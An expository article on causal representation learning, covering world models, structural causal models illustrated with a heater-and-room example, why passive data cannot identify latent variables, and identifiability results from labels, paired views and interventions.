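# Causal representation learning as a middle route between explicit and emergent world models

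## Three ways to get a world model, and what a causal one adds

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover, from raw data such as images or sensor readings, the variables that make up a situation and the mechanisms by which they affect one another. It combines deep learning with the statistical study of cause and effect, two fields that developed separately. If it fully succeeded, it would produce a kind of world model, a representation of how a situation is arranged and how it changes, which a system can use to predict and plan.

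The idea of a world model predates machine learning. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their heads and test actions on them before acting. Researchers still disagree about what counts as a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes researchers who want one mainly to understand the present situation from those who want one mainly for forecasting. It also notes that a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable for control. For causal representation learning, the more important distinction is where a model's variables and rules come from.

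### Written down, emergent, or learned with causal structure

Engineers often write world models by hand. *Business World Model* (2026) describes how early AI planning programs used symbolic descriptions written by programmers. Hand-built models are still used where the setting is known or controllable. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. These include controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, and simulators of epidemics and particle physics. Because people chose the variables and rules of such an explicit world model, they can inspect its assumptions and have some idea where these stop holding. But the approach is limited in scope, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write an accurate enough model of the world economy, a sensitive ecosystem or a human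 user entirely by hand.

In *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out that hand-engineered simulators of systems such as supply chains are also laborious to build and hard to adapt, whereas neural models adapt easily but become inconsistent over long simulations. They have a language model write the simulator from a description in ordinary language. This saves labour, but the description must still supply the entities, the events and their causal dependencies.

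The word "explicit" is also used in a newer sense. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls a world model explicit when an agent learns a rule for how one state leads to the next and can query that rule directly to simulate futures, and implicit when the predictive structure sits inside a representation or a policy with no separate rule to query. Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning agent that trains on futures simulated in its own compressed states, has an explicit world model by this definition. It does not in the older sense, which Chen and colleagues keep, because nobody chose what the coordinates of those states stand for. The older sense is more useful here because the dispute is over who or what supplies the variables.

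At the other end of the range, nobody specifies the variables, and a world model forms inside a network trained for another purpose. The usual example is OthelloGPT, a transformer (the network design behind language models) with 25 million parameters. Its makers trained it on 20 million games of random legal play to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the list of moves so far, without ever giving it a picture of the board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes how researchers can still read the board from the network's internal activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to those activations, and can change the predicted move by editing that internal representation of the board.

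*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the network predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions. A linear probe recovers the squares with an accuracy of about 0.99 if it labels discs "mine" and "theirs" relative to the player to move. If it labels them black and white, accuracy falls to about 0.75, a level that the placement of discs explains without any of the game's flips. The emergent world model therefore represents the board relative to the player to move, and people found this representation because they already knew what an Othello board is. For a cell or an economy, they may not know in advance which variables to look for.

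Good prediction also doesn't settle whether a network's world model is sound. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of OthelloGPT trained on real championship games. When two different openings lead to the same board, it may predict a move after one and reject the same move after the other. Most of its games became invalid when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer criteria for such cases: a simple function must be able to read the state from the network's activations, and an equally simple function must not be able to read it from the raw input. They deliberately leave out the effects of actions, which are the starting point for the causal question.

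In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) advise against both ends of this range, whether treating the world model as an unstructured black box or assuming that the right variables and mechanisms have already been specified. They place current methods between the two. The states Dreamer learns need not have causal meaning. LeJEPA, which learns by predicting representations instead of pixels, has formal guarantees about recovering latent variables, the unrecorded quantities that shape the data, but it does not by itself supply mechanisms or identify which variable an agent's action would change. Causal dynamics methods find sparse dependencies, but only when given the state variables. None of these methods goes all the way from raw observations to variables and then to mechanisms.

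Causal representation learning attempts a middle route between explicit and emergent world models. People specify the model's form (a modest number of variables, causal arrows between them, and mechanisms that mostly stay the same) and try to learn its content from data. Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason to want such a model beyond its being a compromise. They rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Machine-learned causal models that people can test against models from the scientific literature are at level 2, and causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3.

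### A heater, a room and three kinds of question

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Take a room with a heater. Let z1 be the heater setting and z2 the room temperature, each measured as a deviation from its usual value in convenient units:

z1 = e1

z2 = z1 + e2

Here e1 and e2 are independent standard normal noise. Each equation is a mechanism. The causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, has a single arrow from z1 to z2. Each equation assigns the value on its right to the variable on its left, so turning up the heater warms the room, but warming the room in some other way does not turn the dial. Both variables are latent. Only the sensor readings x = f(z) are recorded, where the mixing function f is unknown and may blend setting and temperature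 in every reading.

Suppose for now that z1 and z2 are directly visible, without sensors. The first thing one can do is observe. Somebody reads a temperature of 2 and wants to infer the heater setting. Temperature has variance 2, half of it due to the heater, so the best guess for the setting is 1, with a remaining variance of one half.

Suppose a hot-air blower holds the room temperature at 2. This is an intervention, an outside change to one mechanism. It replaces the second equation with z2 = 2 and leaves the first alone, so the heater setting still has mean 0 and variance 1. The expected setting is 1 if we observe z2 = 2, but 0 if we intervene to set it, written do(z2 = 2) in standard notation. The blower's intervention is perfect because the temperature no longer depends on the heater setting. A soft intervention changes this dependence without removing it. For example, a draughty window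 might change the second equation to z2 = 0.5 z1 + e2.

In the other direction, seeing and doing happen to agree. The expected temperature is 2 whether one finds the heater at 2 or sets it there. They may no longer agree if the occupant turns the heater up whenever a cold front is coming and nobody records the weather. High settings might then go with low temperatures in the log, and a predictor trained on the log might forecast a cold room from a high setting. That forecast could be accurate as long as the occupant keeps the habit, but it would be useless for deciding where to set the heater. For this reason, Kori and Russo accept an action-conditioned prediction as a statement about intervention only under certain conditions, chiefly that the actions were random or that no unmeasured factor drives both action and outcome.

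The third kind of question is counterfactual. On one evening the heater was at 1 and the temperature was 1.5. What would the temperature have been that evening with the heater at 0? The usual procedure, which *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) states as an algorithm, has three steps. Abduction infers the noise from the evidence, which gives e2 = 0.5. Action replaces the first equation with z1 = 0. Prediction runs the altered model with the inferred noise and gives a temperature of 0.5. This is higher than the expected temperature of 0 for an arbitrary evening with the heater at 0, because the counterfactual keeps whatever made this particular evening warmer than its heater explains. Interventional questions can be answered without abduction, and purely observational ones without action.

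Each kind of question requires more of the model than the one before. Suppose we reverse the arrow, so that temperature is normal with variance 2 and the heater setting is half the temperature plus noise of variance one half. This model produces exactly the same joint distribution of z1 and z2 as the original, so no amount of passive data can distinguish the two. But in the reversed model, the blower would change the expected heater setting to 1. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data leave interventional and counterfactual answers underdetermined, a result that *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) takes as background.

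Interventional distributions don't determine counterfactuals either. We can keep the arrow from heater to temperature but change the second equation so that it adds e2 when the setting is above 0.5 and subtracts it otherwise. Normal noise is symmetric, so every observational and interventional distribution stays the same, but the counterfactual temperature for that evening changes from 0.5 to −0.5. Even a complete set of experiments on the room could not distinguish the two equations, so choosing between them requires an assumption about how the noise enters.

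### The programme of 2021

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) set the field's agenda. It begins by ranking models by what one can do with them, as shown in the table below. The question marks are in the original.

| What one can do with the model | Statistical | Causal graphical | Structural causal | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict while conditions stay fixed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
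| Predict after an intervention or shift | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Settle counterfactual questions | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gain insight into the physics | no | ? | ? | yes |
| Learn it from data | yes | ? | ? | ? |

A mechanistic model is typically a set of coupled differential equations, and usually an intelligent human has to devise it. A statistical model can be learned from passive data, but it holds only while conditions stay the same. For example, the number of storks predicts the human birth rate in Europe reasonably well, but importing storks would not raise the birth rate. The models in the two middle columns differ in the same way as the two versions of the temperature equation. A causal graphical model has the arrows and conditional distributions, which are enough for interventions, but counterfactuals need the equations with their noise terms. The hope of the programme is that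 weak, generic assumptions can replace the expert who would otherwise write the model, bringing the question marks under the two causal models in the last row closer to a yes.

The main such assumption is the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the mechanisms generating a system's variables do not influence or carry information about one another. In the heater example, changing how people set the dial does not change how the heater warms the room, and knowing everything about people's habits with the dial would reveal nothing about the physics of the room. The variables themselves can still be dependent. Setting and temperature have a correlation of about 0.71, so a method that requires uncorrelated coordinates, as much earlier work on separating factors of variation did, cannot recover them.

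From this, Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesize that small changes in a distribution tend to come from changes in a few mechanisms, provided the system is described by its causal factors. They call this sparse mechanism shift. Suppose the average heater setting rises from 0 to 1 in winter. In the causal description, the distribution of the setting z1 changes, but the distribution of the temperature z2 given z1 does not. If the same data are described by the distribution of temperature and the distribution of setting given temperature, both change. Average temperature rises to 1, and the best guess of the setting at a temperature t goes from t/2 to (t + 1)/2. Their example is altitude and temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes differs between the two countries, but temperature should depend on altitude in nearly the same way in both.

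If the hypothesis is right, there is some reason to prefer a description in which changes are sparse to one in which everything changes at once, and a learner can search for a sparse description without anyone naming the variables. Changes in raw data are seldom sparse. When a finger moves and a cube falls, only the positions of the finger and the cube change in the scene, but a large share of the pixels in the image changes. A shift of camera or lighting may change every pixel.

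How far the hypothesis holds is less clear. It is qualified with "tend" and "usually", and a large enough upheaval may change many mechanisms together. The principle behind it also assumes that the system divides into separable parts and that the arrows between them never form a loop. An ordinary thermostat breaks the second assumption, because the heater changes the temperature and the temperature controls the heater. Giving each moment its own variables removes the loop. Schölkopf and colleagues add that the equations alone are not quite a complete causal model, which should also state which interventions it is meant to cover.

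### The learning problem

So far we have assumed that the heater setting and the temperature are observed directly. Most work on causality likewise takes the variables as given and studies only how to find the causal arrows between them. Causal representation learning drops this assumption. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) states the problem in statistical form. The data are x = f(z) plus measurement noise, and a causal graph relates the components of z. The task is to infer f, z, the graph and the mechanisms from x.

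In Perturb-Seq experiments, laboratories use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disturb chosen genes, then measure the expression of many genes in each of many single cells. Genes often act together, so the natural causal variables may be biological programs that no instrument measures directly, each affecting the expression of many genes. Images are a clearer example, because rotating an object or changing the background is a meaningful intervention, while changing a single pixel generally isn't.

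Moran and Aragam distinguish this task from the one at which generative AI has done so well. An image generator only has to match the distribution of x, and its internal coordinates need not correspond to anything in particular. In causal representation learning, the goal is to recover the coordinates themselves. Schölkopf and colleagues expected that full recovery would often be unrealistic, and that which variables one can extract, and how finely, would depend on the shifts and interventions in the data. Identifiability is the question of whether the data single out the true variables. If the sensors in the heated room had recorded only ordinary evenings, x might not distinguish setting and temperature from other pairs of numbers that fit the readings equally well.

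## Why passive observation does not fix the variables

Suppose the sensors in the heated room record a million ordinary evenings, and two laboratories each fit a model x = f(z) to the readings. Both models fit perfectly, but the laboratories may still disagree about what z is. If they do, recording another million ordinary evenings will not show which laboratory is right.

### What identifiability means

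*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a probabilistic model as identifiable if two different parameter values never produce the same distribution of observations. One of its examples of an unidentifiable model is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. It is 84% whether both parameters are 1 or both are 2, so no number of tosses can distinguish these cases. A better estimation algorithm would not help, because the problem is in the model.

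In a latent-variable model, the parameters are the mixing function f and the distribution of the latent variables. Take any invertible transformation m and describe the situation by m(z) instead of z. If we also replace f by f∘m⁻¹, which first undoes m and then applies f, every reading comes out as before:

f(m⁻¹(m(z))) = f(z) = x

So every invertible m gives an alternative description that fits the data equally well. Only the model class can exclude it, meaning the sets of mixing functions and latent distributions that the modeller allows. The alternative remains possible if f∘m⁻¹ is an allowed mixing function and m(z) has an allowed distribution. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, prove that a model's ambiguities are exactly the transformations that meet both conditions, so restricting either set can reduce the ambiguity. They call a model strongly identifiable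 if only the identity transformation meets both conditions, and weakly identifiable if others do too. Component-wise recovery is a form of weak identifiability in which the remaining transformations only reorder the variables and rescale each one separately, linearly or nonlinearly.

Moran and Aragam distinguish statistical identifiability, which concerns f and the distribution of z, from causal identifiability, which concerns the graph and its mechanisms. Neither implies the other, and both can fail when the data are passively observed.

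### The wrong variables

Let z1 and z2 be the settings of two unconnected heaters, independent and standard normal. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

ẑ1 = (z1 + z2)/√2

ẑ2 = (z2 − z1)/√2

Each new coordinate has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are independent, so ẑ1 and ẑ2 are again two independent standard normals. If the model class includes all linear mixing functions, the rotated description passes both tests.

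The difference appears when someone uses the model to control the heaters. An analyst who has learned the rotated coordinates sets them to (2, 0), expecting to turn up one heater and leave the other at its usual value. Undoing the rotation gives z1 = z2 = 2/√2, so both heaters go to about 1.41. A second analyst, whose model happens to have the true coordinates, enters the same numbers and gets one heater at 2 and the other at 0. Any other angle of rotation would have fitted the data too.

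Statisticians have known this problem for decades from factor analysis, where they call it factor rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that means and covariances determine a normal distribution completely, and n variables have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to fix the n² entries of a mixing matrix. Many deep generative models also assume independent normal latent variables, so they have the same problem.

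### The wrong arrow

Someone who has recovered the variables perfectly can still get the effect of an intervention wrong. In the single-heater example, even if the setting and the temperature are directly visible, the model with the arrow reversed fits passive data as well as the true one. Both models give variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1, and since everything is normal with mean zero, these numbers determine the whole distribution. Yet the reversed model wrongly predicts that the hot-air blower would change the heater setting.

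This tie depends on the noise being normal. Suppose e1 and e2 are instead uniform between −1 and 1. When the temperature is 0, the setting may be anywhere from −1 to 1, but when it is 1.8, the setting must lie between 0.8 and 1. A reversed linear model with independent noise cannot fit this, because it would need the setting to have the same spread at every temperature. Within the class of linear models with non-normal noise, the data therefore determine the arrow's direction. If we allow arbitrary mechanisms, the tie returns, because we can write any joint distribution either as p(z1)·p(z2|z1) or as p(z2)·p(z1|z2).

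When the variables are latent, the two failures combine. A causal graph of the heater setting z1 and the temperature z2 has an arrow between them, but z1 and z2 − z1 are independent, so a graph of that pair needs no arrow. A laboratory that chose the second pair would conclude that nothing in the room affects anything else.

### Curved mixing and the result of 1999

Non-normality also solves the rotation problem when the mixing is linear. Independent component analysis (ICA) separates mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. If the sources are independent and at most one is normal, ICA recovers them up to order and scale. The intuition, from the central limit theorem, is that a sum of independent variables is closer to normal than the variables themselves, so the least normal combinations of the recordings are the original voices.

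Researchers tried to extend this to curved mixing functions. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that the extension fails because an unrestricted mixing function always allows infinitely many solutions with independent components. Their proof constructs such solutions with a method that goes back to Georges Darmois in 1952. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) compares this method to Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization, which makes a set of vectors perpendicular one at a time.

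The construction replaces each value of the first observed coordinate with its rank, the fraction of cases that lie at or below it. These ranks are uniform between 0 and 1. It then replaces each value of the second coordinate with its rank among only those cases that share the same first coordinate. This second rank is uniform whatever the first coordinate was, so it is independent of the first coordinate. A third coordinate gets its rank among cases that share the first two, and so on.

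We can apply this to the evening when the heater was at 1 and the temperature at 1.5. If we start with the heater, its setting has rank 0.84. Evenings with that setting have a mean temperature of 1 and a variance of 1, so the temperature's rank among them is 0.69. If we start with the temperature, its rank is 0.86, and the heater's rank among evenings with that temperature is 0.64. Over many evenings, each procedure produces two independent uniform coordinates, even though heater and temperature are dependent. The second coordinate is the noise e2 on a new scale if we start with the heater, but if we start with the temperature, it is the part of the heater setting that the temperature does not predict, which corresponds to nothing in the room.

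Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that almost any function of the observations, such as the heater setting plus twice the temperature, can be one of a set of independent components. One can construct these components to be uniform and then transform them to have any distributions, including those of the true sources. Finding independent components with the same distributions as the sources is therefore no evidence that the components are the sources.

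In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) describe a second counterexample, which extends the 45-degree rotation to non-normal sources. The construction converts each of two independent sources, uniform between 0 and 1, to a standard normal, rotates the pair, and converts each back to uniform. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, −0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.18). The result is again a pair of independent uniform variables. Linear ICA rules out this alternative pair because the conversions are nonlinear, but an unrestricted mixing function can undo them.

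Gresele and colleagues note that causal assumptions about the latent variables alone don't exclude such artificial solutions. With independent samples, no fixed latent distribution is enough to identify the variables, whether or not its components are independent. Assuming that the variables obey a structural causal model doesn't identify them either, as long as the mixing function is unrestricted. One common measure of the principle of independent causal mechanisms also doesn't exclude the artificial solutions. It requires the density of the causes to be uncorrelated with how strongly the mixing function stretches space at each point. Darmois's construction yields uniform causes, whose constant density is uncorrelated with everything, so the false solution meets this requirement. Gresele and colleagues therefore restrict the mixing function itself.

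Hyvärinen and Pajunen's result is conditional. In Hyvärinen's annotated list, *Publications*, the solution is "highly non-unique if the data has no temporal structure". The construction treats the evenings as independent draws, so their order carries no information. Hyvärinen and Pajunen also proposed an identifiable version in the same paper, which strongly restricts the mixing function.

### A large test of learning without labels

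Twenty years later, many researchers were nevertheless trying to learn component-wise representations, which they called disentangled, from unlabelled images. Their main tool was the variational autoencoder. One network compresses each image into a few numbers, a second reconstructs the image from them, and a penalty keeps the distribution of the numbers close to a chosen one, usually independent standard normals. The competing methods differed in how they further encouraged the numbers to be independent.

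Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) examined the whole approach in theory and in practice in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that for any latent distribution with a density and two or more independent components, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. So if a method sees only the images and recovers the true variables of one generative process, those variables are thoroughly mixed relative to the variables of another process that produces the same images. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that this agrees with the earlier ICA results, but their theorem also shows that the alternative coordinates can be completely entangled.

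They trained six methods at six strengths of regularization, with 50 random seeds on each of seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models with the same network architecture. The images showed simple subjects, such as shapes, cars and toy objects, some with added noise or altered backgrounds. Because they knew the factors that had generated the images, they could score every model on six measures of disentanglement.

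On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed scored higher than a run with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

This would matter less if a user could train many models and keep the best, but scoring them requires labels, and Locatello and colleagues found no reliable substitute. Quantities computable without labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. They also tried reusing the settings that had scored best in another case. With a new seed but the same data set and measure, this did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, only slightly better than chance, when the measure also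 changed.

Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed for a later task. As the paper notes, this is weak evidence against disentanglement itself, because the models had not reliably achieved it. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures sometimes differ on which representations count as disentangled.

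The percentages come from pre-2019 autoencoders tested on toy images, so they are weak evidence about current methods. The theorem still holds, and it changed what researchers tried to do. Locatello and colleagues recommended moving from static, unlabelled data to data with interaction, grouping or temporal structure. According to Moran and Aragam, researchers stopped defining disentanglement as independence and started defining it as identification of the true variables, and later began to allow those variables to depend on each other, as causes and effects do.

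In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) treat the impossibility as settled and ask instead under what conditions recovered structure is causally meaningful. They apply this question to sparse autoencoders, which re-express a language model's internal activations using a few active features at a time. More than one set of features may reconstruct the activations well.

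### What "impossible without assumptions" rules out

The results show that no method can always recover the true variables from independent passive samples if the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function. A larger data set or network would not help, because the rival descriptions imply the same data distribution.

The impossibility results don't rule out recovering the variables within a smaller model class. Linear ICA does this, and other methods do it using time, labels or experiments. Each guarantee applies only if the true process belongs to the assumed class. The guarantees also assume unlimited data, and they don't ensure that the recovered variables mean anything to people.

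An autoencoder can find the true variables even without a guarantee, because its architecture and training procedure favour some solutions over others and may favour the right one on a particular data set. Some of the 12,600 models did score well. But a biologist without labels for the gene programs in a cell could not tell which of several equally well-fitting models to believe.

Many uses of a model do not require its variables to be uniquely determined, because equivalent models generate the same images and make the same predictions as long as conditions do not change. Xi and Bloem-Reddy generalize this by treating a task as having a well-defined answer if every equivalent model gives the same output for it. This criterion lets us rank incomplete kinds of recovery by the causal questions for which equivalent models must give the same answer.

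### Which kind of recovery answers which question

| What the data fix | What stays ambiguous | What one can ask | What one cannot ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | Nothing | Set the temperature to 2 | – |
| Each variable separately (component-wise) | Order of the variables, scale of each | Hold one variable at the level it had in a given recording | Set a variable to 2, or raise it by 1 |
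| Groups of variables (block) | Everything within a group | Replace one whole group by its state in another recording | Change one member of a group |
| A linear blend of all variables | Which blend | Move a recording by the difference between two others | Change one variable or group alone |
| Graph up to ancestors | Which arrows are direct | Whether changing one variable can affect another | The effect with an intermediate variable held fixed |

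The first four rows concern the variables. Predicting how a change in one variable affects others also requires the graph and the mechanisms. Counterfactuals further require an assumption about how the noise enters.

Component-wise recovery is enough to test whether variables are independent, because rescaling each one separately cannot create or remove a dependence. Such tests help find causal arrows, but interventions stated in numbers require more than component-wise recovery. Suppose the learned temperature is the cube of the true one. Setting the learned temperature to 2 sets the true one to 1.26. Raising the learned temperature from 0 to 1 warms the room by 1 unit, but raising it from 1 to 2 warms the room by only 0.26. Papers on disentanglement often demonstrate success by shifting one learned coordinate in equal steps and showing the resulting images. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that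 equivalent models agree on all such shifts only if their coordinates differ by at most a constant offset.

Block recovery is weaker, but Li, Sun and colleagues consider it often more realistic in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026). In an example from Joshi and colleagues, it is the best one could expect. If the sentiment and topic of a text always change together in the data, the learned quantities will not separate them, so one could study the effect of the pair but not of sentiment alone.

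Linear recovery is less useful than block recovery for causal purposes, because changing any one coordinate may change every true variable. It also doesn't determine the graph, because (z1, z2 − z1), the pair that needs no arrow, is a linear blend of heater setting and temperature. Its advantage is that it takes only a few labels to recover the true variables. With two variables and no noise, three labelled recordings are generally enough to work out the blend and recover both exactly.

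Knowledge of the graph is separate from these grades. Moran and Aragam note that soft interventions generally reveal the graph only up to ancestors, meaning which variables lie upstream of which. Suppose the heater affects the temperature and the temperature affects the humidity. The ancestor relations are the same whether or not the heater also dries the air directly. From these relations, an engineer can work out that turning up the heater may change the humidity and that a humidifier will not change the heater setting, but not whether the heater would still affect the humidity if an air conditioner kept the temperature constant.

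## Recovery from side information and structural assumptions

The rotated description of the two heaters fits the data because all evenings are statistically alike. Suppose the log also records whether each evening fell on a weekday or at the weekend. On weekdays both settings have variance 1, but at weekends people adjust the first heater more, and its variance rises to 4. The two settings remain independent throughout. In the coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, both weekend variances are 2.5 and the covariance is −1.5. If a model requires independent variables on both kinds of day, the extra label therefore rules out the rotated coordinates without any experiment on the heaters.

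### A label that changes the distribution

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove a theorem of this kind for curved mixing functions. Their identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE, needs a second observed variable u alongside each reading x, such as a time segment, a class label or the previous reading. The model is

x = f(z) + ε

p(z|u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] · exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u))

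The mixing function f can be any function that maps different latent states to different points, and the noise ε is independent of z. The second line gives each latent variable a distribution from an exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal. Each variable has k fixed functions T, called sufficient statistics, and the weights λ(u) determine how u changes its distribution. Q is a fixed baseline, and Z(u) normalizes the distribution. For a normal variable whose mean and variance both change, k is 2 and the statistics are z and z². If only the variance changes, k is 1 and the statistic is z². The product over i means the latent variables are independent given u.

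The label must also vary enough. With n latent variables, there must be nk + 1 values of u for which the differences λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), λ(u₂) − λ(u₀) and so on are linearly independent. The example of two heaters whose variances change therefore requires three kinds of evening. Variances of (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) meet the condition. If the two variances always rose and fell in proportion, the differences would be multiples of one another and the condition would fail. Weekdays and weekends were enough to exclude the rotation, but the theorem requires a third kind of evening to exclude every curved alternative.

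The proof takes two models that give the same distribution of x for every u. It first removes the noise. Adding independent noise multiplies the Fourier transform of a distribution by that of the noise, so dividing by the latter leaves two equal noiseless distributions. The logarithm of each noiseless density is a sum of three parts:

(terms in x only) + (terms in u only) + Σ T(f⁻¹(x)) · λ(u)

The terms in x only include how much the unknown function f stretches space at each point. Because f is the same for every u, subtracting the equation for u₀ from each of the others cancels these terms. This leaves nk linear equations, which one can solve because the differences in λ are linearly independent:

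T(z) = A · T̃(z̃) + c

Here z and z̃ are the latent values that the two models assign to the same reading, and A is an invertible matrix. Only a linear ambiguity between sufficient statistics remains, instead of unlimited nonlinear alternatives.

One can usually remove most of that ambiguity too. Each true statistic depends on only one true variable, so differentiating the left side with respect to two different true variables gives zero. If k is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough, the right side can be zero only if each learned coordinate also depends on a single true variable, which gives component-wise recovery. The same holds for k = 1 if the statistic is not monotonic, as with z². The main exception is when the variables are normal and only their means change. If weekends raise the first heater's average setting by 1 without changing the variances, the rotated coordinates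 get new means but remain independent, and both descriptions fit again.

The iVAE is an ordinary variational autoencoder whose latent distribution depends on u. Khemakhem and colleagues tested it on five time series, simulated to satisfy the theorem's assumptions and divided into 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. The iVAE reached a mean correlation coefficient (the average correlation between matched learned and true variables) above 0.95, while a standard autoencoder and two disentanglement methods failed to recover the true variables. The published paper also extended the theorem to discrete observations, but the team later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

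For causal purposes, the most serious restriction is that the latent variables must be independent given u. In the example with one heater, the heater setting and room temperature depend on each other in every kind of evening. If the kinds of evening differ only in the variances of the noise terms e1 and e2, an iVAE recovers e1 and e2 as its independent variables. These are the heater setting and z2 − z1, which have no causal arrow between them. The noise terms are useful when the causal variables are directly visible, because one can test whether a proposed cause is independent of its effect's noise. But when the causal variables are latent, an iVAE may recover the noise perfectly and still not have the room temperature as one of its coordinates.

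### Two views of the same situation

Paired observations remove the need to assume that the latent variables are independent. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) considers pairs in which the second view is made by cropping, flipping or recolouring a photograph. The latent variables divide into content, which is identical in both views, and style, a random part of which changes. The variables may depend on each other in any way, and content may cause style, but not the reverse.

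A network then learns to give both views the same output. It could do this by returning the same number for every photograph, so training must also spread the outputs out, for example by pushing apart the outputs for different photographs. An output that depended on style would differ between two views whenever that style changed, so the outputs can depend only on content. Spreading them as widely as possible ensures that they capture all of the content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the network recovers content as a block, up to an invertible function. One version of the theorem helps explain the success of SimCLR, a popular method for learning from unlabelled images, whose training objective approximately combines these two requirements.

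In this theorem, "content" is whatever the chosen alterations leave unchanged. If they distort colour, colour counts as style, which would be a mistake if the goal is to tell ripe fruit from unripe. People choose the alterations using knowledge of the domain, and von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that this is arguably a weak form of supervision.

With more views, the blocks can become smaller. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) describes several instruments that each record part of the same situation. Every overlap between instruments is a recoverable block. Suppose one sensor responds to heater setting and temperature, another to temperature and humidity, and a third to humidity and heater setting. Each pair shares exactly one variable, so the three pairs give component-wise recovery, even though the variables affect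 each other. The modeller must know which sensors overlap and, in the basic version, how many variables they share. The shared values must also be identical, so the sensors have to record the same moment.

A variable that appears in only one view generally remains ambiguous. If z1 is shared and z2 is not, a model can store z2 − z1 in place of z2 and add z1 back when it reconstructs the reading. Yao and colleagues show that this problem disappears if the representation keeps all the information in the reading and the unshared variables are independent of the shared ones, though causally connected variables usually aren't independent.

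### Before and after an unknown change

The views so far reveal what stayed the same, and *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) also uses what changed. Its data are pairs of readings taken before and after an intervention on one variable, with all other noise held fixed. In the counterfactual evening from the heater example, somebody turns the heater off, and setting and temperature go from (1, 1.5) to (0, 0.5). If a blower instead sets the temperature to 2, they go from (1, 1.5) to (1, 2). The learner sees only the two sensor readings and is not told which variable was the target.

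Intervening on the heater changes the setting and the temperature by equal amounts, while intervening on the temperature changes only the temperature. The states before and after an intervention together consist of four numbers, but each kind of intervention confines them to its own three-dimensional surface. Any alternative description that produces the same pairs of readings must map these surfaces onto its own, so its interventions correspond one to one with the true ones.

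A perfect intervention also gives its target a new value that is independent of the earlier state, so the matching coordinate in the rival description must receive an independent value too. Brehmer and colleagues prove that, for real-valued variables, this is possible only if the coordinate depends on a single true variable. The other variables that change after an intervention reveal the arrows of the causal graph. The pairs therefore identify each variable separately, along with the graph and the mechanisms, up to the same relabelling and rescaling. Because each pair shows a counterfactual outcome, the pairs can also distinguish the two temperature equations that no set of ordinary experiments could separate.

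The theorem needs perfect interventions on every variable, one at a time, and mechanisms that can be inverted to recover the noise. Training is also difficult in practice, because learning the graph requires the variables, and learning the variables is hard without the graph. A model that Brehmer and colleagues trained with an explicit graph could get stuck on a wrong one. Their alternative represents each state by its noise terms, computed as if no one had intervened. Turning the heater from 1 to 0 then changes e1 from 1 to 0 and leaves e2 at 0.5, while the blower changes e2 from 0.5 to 1 and leaves e1 unchanged. The only noise term that changes identifies the intervention's target, and the graph can be extracted after training.

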